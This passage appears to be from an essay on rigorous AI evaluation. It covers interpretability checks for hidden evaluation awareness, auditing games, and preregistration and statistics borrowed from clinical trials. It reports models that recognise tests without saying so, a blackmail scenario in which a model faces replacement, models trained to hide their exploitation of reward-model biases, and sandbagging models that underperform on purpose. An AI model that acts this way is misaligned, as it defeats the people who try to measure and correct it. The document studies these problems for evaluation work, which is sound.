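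The method's most important use so far is finding when a model is aware that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

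To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The model stated its awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail evaluation.

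Checking 50 places makes false alarms likely. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of descriptions, independently of one another, it flags a transcript with probability

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

That is 5% if f is 0.1% and 39% if f is 1%. The percentages therefore mean little until the evaluator applies the same rule to real use. The researchers did this, and the rule flagged 2 of 50 programming conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just over the 5% line may not differ from real use.

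The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. In eleven evaluations, they rewrote the prompts to look more like messages from real users, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a note from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that the measure responds to awareness, but it doesn't show how much awareness there is. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure found less than the model openly stated, because 50 random tokens from a long response often missed the relevant passage.

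### What happened when Anthropic suppressed awareness

If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, it should behave worse when an evaluator suppresses that recognition. Anthropic has tried this on several models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations and with directions from pairs of prompts that called a scenario real or fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested.

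Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. It had limited effects on other evaluations, according to the system card passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview results, reports the same pattern, with more cooperation with misuse and little change in deception or attempts to gain power. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

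Anthropic gave two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the model will cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The other is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises bad intentions, and that it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. If the second is right, steering removed a safeguard that also works outside tests. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which is right.

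The autoencoder study's samples of real use included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If Opus 4.6 spotted misuse by suspecting a test, its measured awareness should have been high in those conversations, but it was low in all the samples of real use. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because the measure missed stated awareness in the blackmail evaluation and could also have missed awareness here.

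The limited effects on deception are reassuring only if steering removed the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz reports that in Anthropic's tests, steering made Opus 4.6 say less about being tested but had less effect on unstated awareness, at least by some measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later applied their own measure to transcripts from nine of the steered evaluations. In six, the model had shown almost no awareness before steering. In the other three, stated and unstated awareness both fell as the steering grew stronger.

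For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported evaluation awareness with a stricter measure. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

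The effect of awareness on behaviour matters more than how often awareness occurs. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds ten cases of misbehaviour, all among the 570 in which awareness shaped no choice. The overall rate is 1%. If the model would have misbehaved just as often in the other 430 had it believed they were real, the rate would be 10/570, or 1.8%. But the scenarios a model recognises are likely to be the most extreme ones, and the transcripts don't rule out that it would have misbehaved in all 430. The rate could then be anything from 1% to 44%. The summary by hugobowne suggests relying more on the transcripts without awareness, which is sensible for situations like those but leaves out the extreme ones the audit was designed to cover. A suppression experiment is the most direct way to narrow the range, provided the steering suppresses awareness and changes little else.

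### Mechanisms of drugs and of models

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of effects through which it works. Doctors can confirm one part of that chain without learning whether patients benefit. Aducanumab cleared amyloid in both of Biogen's trials, but only one showed a clinical benefit. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs caused more patients to die, even though they reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death.

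Like a brain scan for amyloid, a probe measures an internal state that may or may not affect the outcome. Steering is more informative because the evaluator changes the state directly and sees the behaviour within minutes, whereas Biogen had to wait a year and a half. But the evaluator still sees only how the model behaves in the test scenario. A steered model's refusal to blackmail an imaginary engineer is a surrogate for what it would do with a real one.

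Knowing the mechanism can help an evaluator predict where a surrogate will fail. If a model reports planted errors because it suspects it is being tested, those reports should become rarer as the tasks grow more realistic. If it reports them because it was instructed to be accurate, realism should make no difference, but instructing it to finish the work no matter what might. Evaluators can test both explanations with little effort by varying the tasks and the instructions.

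### Audits of models with a planted fault

It is easiest to judge whether white-box access improves testing when someone already knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a model organism with a hidden fault, and other teams try to find the fault. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They had trained it on invented research papers about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, and a more harmful one was to give answers lower scores if they advised seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its reasons.

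Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three worked out that the model was exploiting what it believed about reward models. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed. The game can't show how much of the three teams' success came from the weights and how much from the data. Later work with AI agents as auditors suggested that the data mattered a great deal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, and failed with one whose training data left out the invented papers. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search the data.

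Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then separated the two advantages by giving auditing agents different sets of tools. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations could find the root cause without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then find a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without the data. Agents that could search only the data from the model's first stage of training did well by searching alone, and adding the descriptions did not help. They did better than agents with all the data, which spent their time searching the later stages because they expected the fault to come from there.

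The scoring somewhat favoured the new tool. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases, which is a fact about the model's internals. The researchers also extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for internal evidence, then adjusted it until it agreed with their own grading of 22 reports. These decisions were reasonable, since the old scheme gave no credit for valid evidence, but another team might have made different ones. Reading the activations helped agents explain the model's odd habits, but made no significant difference to how many they found.

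In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box tests failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Probes showed more promise, but the first team's training could make them give wrong results too. Briefly training the models on the task was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability, and a single correct example was enough. This also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. The method requires access to change the weights, but it does not require evaluators to interpret activations.

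Planting these faults may have made them all easier to find. The reward-model organism had been trained on documents that named its biases and described them as known, so it had a ready-made concept for the verbalizer to put into words. A model that developed a bias by accident would have no such concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot describe some of what its activations contain. For example, it might be unable to state its secret trigger even though a probe could detect it.

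### Choosing among probes, layers and directions

White-box methods give evaluators at least as many choices as prompts do. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, making 480 probes. For each dataset, they picked the probe that scored best on one set of texts, then reported its accuracy on those same texts. The highest of the six scores was 0.829, where 0.5 is guessing.

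Luck cannot explain a score as high as 0.829. If the set had 400 texts of each kind, a useless probe's score would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the best of 480 independent useless probes would average about 0.56. But choosing the top scorer could easily account for its lead over the runner-up, which scored 0.816. The same applies to the steering experiment, which tried 15 features at four strengths. With 1,000 questions, the best of 60 useless attempts would recover about 6% of the lost accuracy by chance, far less than the 25% recovered with the best feature or the 22% with the emoticon feature.

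The greater danger is a real effect with the wrong explanation. The emoticon feature would probably recover about as much accuracy in a rerun, so repeating the experiment would not reveal the mistake. The researchers had included five other features as controls, expecting them not to work, and these exposed the problem. Steering with random directions of the same strength is a similar control, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used when they changed what Opus 4.6 represented about its rewards.

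In that experiment, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the edited description back into an activation, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often than under random steering. But the original behaviour depended heavily on the size of the reward and on the sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A finding can therefore pass a good causal test and still hold only under narrow conditions.

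The choice of layer also matters. In the audit of the reward-model organism, an autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. The descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what they had in common. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same organism had located the concept there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have earlier work to rely on, and might train an autoencoder at the wrong layer and conclude that the fault was absent.

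Training an autoencoder takes days, which limits how many layers anyone will try. By Vaccaro's argument, this limit gives some protection against false findings. An investigator reading the output has no such limit. Fifty descriptions, each with four or five statements, provide more than 200 statements to choose from, and a striking one is easy to quote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer direct questions about activations, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because simply rewording a question changed the accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

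### Who can look inside

Anyone can use these methods on a model whose weights are public. Nguyen and colleagues did all their experiments in about 40 hours on one rented chip. Only the developer can use the methods on the leading closed models, unless it gives others access.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for giving auditors more than black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors who have the weights can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see related material such as the training data and documentation. Developers worry that access will lead to theft of the weights. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work at the developer's premises, or use software that runs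 their experiments without giving them a copy. The auditing games support both main requests, and if anything support the one for training data more strongly.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host outside evaluators inside their companies. As written, OpenAI's November agreements come close to what Casper and colleagues asked for, but they cover only four organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model underlying Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, so its findings don't apply exactly to the released model. METR also had to rely on Anthropic's word for some of the evidence, such as the model's results on an internal benchmark of month-long research tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz thinks METR ran too few tests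 of its own to support firm conclusions.

Even with limited access, evaluators can produce findings that a developer would not have published alone. Days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (95% interval 1.6 to 2.3). Mowshowitz points out that this estimate makes it hard for Anthropic to state confidently, as its system card does, that the factor is below 2. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

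No outsider has published a comparable check on evaluation awareness in Anthropic's closed models, so the 43% for Mythos 5.2 rests on the company's own tools and judges. The autoencoder study used Claude models at nearly every stage, to write the first training summaries, check the descriptions for false claims, carry out the audits and grade the reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to this practice because models from one family may agree because they share assumptions. An outside team with the weights could repeat the measurement using a judge from another company, or build its own probe and see whether it flags the same transcripts.

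## Whether rules from clinical trials solve the problem of cheap reruns

An outside team can check only the results somebody chose to publish. Medicine had this weakness for decades, because a company could run four trials and publish one, or measure ten outcomes in a single trial and report the best. Trialists, journals and regulators responded with rules about what researchers must decide and make public before they see any results.

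### The trial rules

Before enrolling patients, a trialist enters the treatment, the planned number of patients and the outcomes to be measured in a public register, which keeps a dated record of every change. The US government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. Leading medical journals have refused to publish unregistered trials since 2005, and a 2007 US law requires companies to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase. If a trialist never reports the results of a registered trial, anyone can see that they are missing.

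The trialist also names a primary outcome, which determines whether the trial succeeds or fails. Biogen named the 18-point dementia scale for both EMERGE and ENGAGE, so a better result on some other scale could not have made ENGAGE a success.

If several outcomes matter equally, the trialist has to share the 5% allowance for false positives among them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each of m outcomes at a threshold of 5%/m. Another is to test the outcomes in a fixed order, each at 5%, and stop at the first failure, as Biogen did with its secondary endpoints. A false claim then requires a false positive on the first outcome in the list that the drug does not affect, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

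Early looks at the data use up some of the allowance too. In the earlier example, an evaluator who tested at the 5% threshold after every 100 scenarios, up to 500, got a false positive about 14% of the time. Trialists avoid this by planning the looks in advance and making each test stricter. The table gives two standard sets of p-value thresholds for five looks, named after the statisticians who proposed them. Either set keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

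| Scenarios completed | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 300 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Trialists often prefer the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. These allow a trial to stop early only if the evidence is overwhelming, and they leave the final test almost as easy to pass as it would be if nobody had checked the results earlier.

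### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that these rules matter comes from Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015). They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when registration had become standard. If the underlying rate of positive results had not changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

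Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo had not changed, and industry-funded trials were no more likely to succeed. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. Under the older habits, some of those 12 might have been published as successes.

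But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. All the later trials were on the register and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the result. For example, ordinary care had improved, and many patients were already taking statins and other effective drugs, so a new treatment had less benefit to add. Researchers may also have tested their most promising ideas first.

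Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports from the same years. In a Registered Report, the journal accepts the study plan before the data exist. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, so the gap may exaggerate the format's effect, but the direction fits what Kaplan and Irvin found.

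Registration also works only if somebody compares the paper with the register. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals, they found that 58 had discrepancies in their outcomes that needed correcting.

### Preregistering an AI evaluation

Vaccaro has written a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. The table applies it to the test of whether a model cheats on programming tasks.

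| Field | What the evaluator fixes in advance | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version and date of access; for downloadable models, the exact file and how coarsely it rounds the weights | Switching to a version that gives a better result |
| Settings and budget | Temperature, seeds, token limits, timeouts, retries | Giving one condition more room to think |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, with any examples and retrieved documents | Quiet rewording |
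| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the evaluator tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Presenting a search as a single test |
| Type of analysis | Which analyses test a hypothesis and which look for new ones | Presenting a surprise as a prediction |
| Outcome and test | Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Choosing the measure afterwards |
| LLM judge | The judge's version and prompt, and what to do if it refuses or judges disagree | Regrading until the score improves |
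| Exclusions | Treatment of refused, garbled or filtered answers | Dropping inconvenient runs |
| Robustness checks | Every prompt, model and setting to vary, and how to combine the results | Reporting only the variants that agree |
| Later stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot | Inventing the rule after seeing the data |
| Sharing | Where the outputs, data and code will be | Leaving readers unable to check |
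| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a finished experiment |

The rules for later stages make the template less rigid than it looks. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switches to harder items from a backup set if it's above 90%. Both changes are legitimate because the researcher wrote the rules in advance.

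The pilot history is the field that AI evaluations need most. An evaluator may well have tried 15 prompts in a morning, whereas a trialist seldom has 15 earlier versions of a pivotal trial to disclose. Vaccaro regards developing a prompt as part of designing the experiment, not as misconduct, but she worries that the evaluator may have kept the fifteenth prompt because it produced the expected result.

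How much this matters depends on whether the registered test reuses the pilot's items. If it does, the luck that helped the winning prompt in the pilot also inflates the final result. If the items are new, the final result is a fair estimate of what happens under that prompt. But the result may hold only for that prompt, and a reader can't tell without knowing about the other 14.

It would be better to publish the pilot scores, which the evaluator already has in the logs, than only the number of prompts tried. An evaluator who saw cheating under 14 of 15 prompts has a more robust finding than one who saw it under only one, but both would report "15".

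Any one registered specification is arbitrary, so Vaccaro also lets researchers register a set, such as the 120 in the cheating example, with a rule for combining the results.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose a developer compares a new model's rate of cheating with the rates of five older ones. Bonferroni would test every comparison at 0.05/5 = 0.01. Holm's method is just as safe and finds more real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The p-values here are invented:

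| Older model | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| B | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| C | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| D | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | No, so stop here |
| E | 0.200 | – | No |

Without correction the developer would claim four differences. Bonferroni would allow one, and Holm allows three.

To see why the thresholds can safely rise, suppose that k of the comparisons involve no real difference. All k stay on the list until the evaluator makes a false claim, so the threshold for the first false claim is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of k p-values falls below 0.05/k by luck is at most 5%.

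Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free program for such calculations, to apply Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, the exam-question benchmark. Nine models make 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

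All three gaps narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. A textbook formula gives each gap a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03 on its own, which would count as significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so the calculation had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. If pairing the answers halved the variance, as Wang found it usually does, all three gaps would be clearly significant. Chandrahas therefore calls the count an upper bound.

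Correction also accounts only for chance. The published table does not show whether all nine scores came from the same harness. Su and colleagues shifted small models' MMLU scores by 18 points or more by changing the character between examples. A lead of 0.8 points means little compared with a shift that large, even if the lead is statistically significant.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) had access to the answers to individual questions. In a simulation of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. Six real models scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction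 and three afterwards.

One of those three narrowly missed the threshold under another defensible method, which models the questions and their subjects separately (its p-value was 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033). The choice of correction is therefore one more forking path, and the evaluator should name the method in advance.

It would be a mistake to correct every safety test for multiple comparisons. Suppose a developer may release a model only after showing that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour is below its limit. If one kind is actually above its limit, the model can pass only if the test for that kind errs, which has a chance of at most 5%. The ordinary threshold is therefore strict enough, because the model has to pass all 20 tests. The claim that a model misbehaves in at least one of 20 ways does need correction if it rests on statistics. Even then, an evaluator shouldn't discard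 a warning that misses the corrected threshold, since following it up takes little effort.

### Looking at the data after every run

Trialists plan a handful of looks at the data because each one takes work. An evaluator sees results arrive continuously and will want to check them all the time. Some methods now remain valid however often the evaluator looks.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the cheating rate is above 1%, and suspects that it is about 3%. Start with a score of 1. After each cheating run, multiply the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and after each honest run multiply it by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98. After c cheating runs and h honest ones the score is

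E = 3ᶜ × 0.98ʰ

If the true rate is 1% or less, the score E doesn't grow on average, just as a gambler's money doesn't grow on average at fair odds. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score, starting from 1, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So the evaluator can check after every run and stop as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The evaluator stops once the score reaches 20. Six cheating runs out of 200 give a score of about 14, so the evaluator continues, but seven give about 43, and the evaluator would have stopped. If the true rate is 3%, the score takes between 230 and 310 runs on average to reach 20, so the evaluator needn't pay for all 2,000. Stopping early is most useful for agent tasks that cost several dollars each.

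The guarantee requires each run to be an independent chance to cheat, so every run should use a new task. It also covers only one test. An evaluator who resets the score to 1 and tries a new prompt whenever the score stays low is choosing among tests, and needs to correct for that.

### Fresh and hidden test items

If an evaluator tunes the prompt on one set of tasks and reports the score on another, the tuning can't inflate the score through luck. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends splitting a benchmark into three sets: two to five items for trying things out, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result, which the evaluator must not look at during tuning. The network, which links government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls mixing the sets one of the most common and consequential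 mistakes.

An evaluator who holds the final test set can still peek at it, so it is safer for somebody else to hold it. NIST (2026) has launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the test and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

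For now AITE does little for safety. NIST's *FAQs* list its first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, and warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026 in partnership with NIST's AI centre, is a hidden test more closely related to safety. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn and overfit to widely distributed tests, so governments need tests that no model has seen.

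Hidden items become less useful with each use, because every published score gives developers some information about them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) found a way to slow this loss. The holder of the hidden items compares a model's score on them with its score on public items, and reports only the public score if the two roughly agree. Otherwise, the holder reports the hidden score with random noise added. Developers then learn about the hidden items mainly when they have overfitted to the public ones.

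### Advice and obligation

NIST is writing guidelines for AI evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and evaluators are free to ignore it. The international network's guidance still cited this initial draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people do things. ("SI" is for super intelligence, a term the centre has also adopted in its name.)

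Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Its signatories had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

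The international network completed its guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Besides the three-way split, the network wants evaluators to record every change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. This record is close to Vaccaro's pilot history. The network also calls preregistration best practice, but only in the glossary, which defines it as drafting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work on the model starts. The definition doesn't require evaluators to publish the plan, and outsiders can't use an unpublished plan to find out that a test was abandoned.

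The network's guidance also excludes tests of agents, of how models tend to behave, and of how much they help people, which are the tests with the most room for adjustment. The cheating test measures how an agent tends to behave, so it falls entirely outside the guidance's scope, although the network says many of the guidance's practices also suit agents.

European law requires more. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be internally and externally valid, and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. These standards apply to finished evaluations, though, and don't require companies to publish their plans beforehand, as American drug companies must.

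### Objections to fixing the plan in advance

International standards take years to agree, so a protocol fixed in one may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. This is much less of a problem for a single test, because an evaluator can register a plan in the morning, finish the runs that afternoon and register a revised plan for the next model. Trialists also amend protocols partway through, as Biogen did when it raised the dose, and the register shows when they did so.

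Evaluators also worry about missing dangers that nobody predicted. Preregistration allows them to report an unexpected break-in even if it wasn't the primary outcome, just as trialists report unexpected deaths whatever their primary outcome is. The evaluator should publish a verified transcript of the break-in at once, as an exploratory finding, and then register a test of how often it happens.

Secret reruns are the most serious problem for copying the trial rules. Patients, doctors, hospitals and ethics committees know that a drug trial took place, so a company can hardly hide one. But a developer can test a model on its own computers overnight, delete the logs and register the experiment the next day. Vaccaro admits that the attestation does not guarantee compliance. She argues that signing a false statement is riskier for a researcher than staying silent, and points out that medical researchers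 register reviews of existing studies even though anyone could redo those reviews in secret at no cost.

That is a fair reply for academics, whose careers depend on their reputations. It would be weaker for a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release. The stronger protection there is to withhold the test items from the company, so that it can't secretly rerun the test. An outside body that holds the items also knows how many times each developer has taken the test, and can publish the number.

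Finally, a developer whose model fails can retrain it and try again, which a drug company can't do with a molecule. Retraining is good if it removes the fault. But if a test wrongly clears a faulty model 10% of the time, it will clear at least one of ten faulty versions about 65% of the time. Evaluators could adapt the trial rule for interim looks and divide the error allowance among versions. The first version would get 2.5% and each later one half as much as the one before, so the total would never exceed 5%.

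Runs are cheap enough to make this practical. To show that a failure rate is below r with an error allowance of a, an evaluator needs ln(1/a)/r runs with no failures. If r is 0.1%, the first version needs about 3,700 runs and the sixth about 7,200. The sixth version's error allowance is 1/32 of the first's, but it needs only about twice as many runs. This only limits the chance of passing by luck. A developer that trains on tasks resembling the test may remove the fault on those tasks and leave it elsewhere.

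### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

Evaluators can explore first and then follow a plan. Most of these objections hold only if they have to choose between the two. In the cheating example, the evaluator could try all 120 specifications on 100 tasks, follow up anything odd and rewrite the prompt at will. If the model turns out to cheat mainly on long tasks with a deadline, the evaluator then registers that claim with one primary outcome, writes 400 new tasks and runs each once.

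A lucky result will probably not be repeated in a confirmation on new tasks, and a real one gets a rate that selection hasn't inflated. Running 400 new tasks at a dollar a run costs $400. Writing them costs $40,000, at two hours per task and $50 an hour. The total is slightly less than the median pivotal trial spends on one patient.

Trialists explore too, but confirming what they find can take years, as it would have for Biogen's theory about the change of dose. An evaluator can often confirm a finding within weeks, and so has less excuse for leaving a striking one unconfirmed.

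### When there are too few new items

The method depends on a supply of new items, which many evaluations don't have. If an evaluator follows the international network's suggested split and keeps 30% of a 200-task test for the final result, that result rests on only 60 tasks. For the earlier test in which the chance of success varied evenly between items, the margin of error with ten runs of each task rises from 4.4 points to 8.0. The problem is worse for rare behaviour. A model that never cheats on 60 tasks could still have a cheating rate of 5%, so the test can't distinguish a 3% rate from none. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more, but no way of splitting a small benchmark works well.

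Agent tests usually have the fewest and most expensive items. PaperBench has 20 research papers, so setting aside 30% of them would reserve only six. When each new cybersecurity task requires an unpublished software flaw worth $50,000 or more, a fresh set of 400 tasks would cost at least $20 million, about as much as the median pivotal trial.

Other items may have been in the model's training data, even though they are new to the evaluator. Even when an item is secret, an outside evaluator who sends it to a model on a company's servers gives the company a copy. A contract can forbid the company to keep the item or train on it, but the evaluator can't easily check. For the leading closed models, a careful evaluator would use each secret item for only one confirmation and budget for replacing it.
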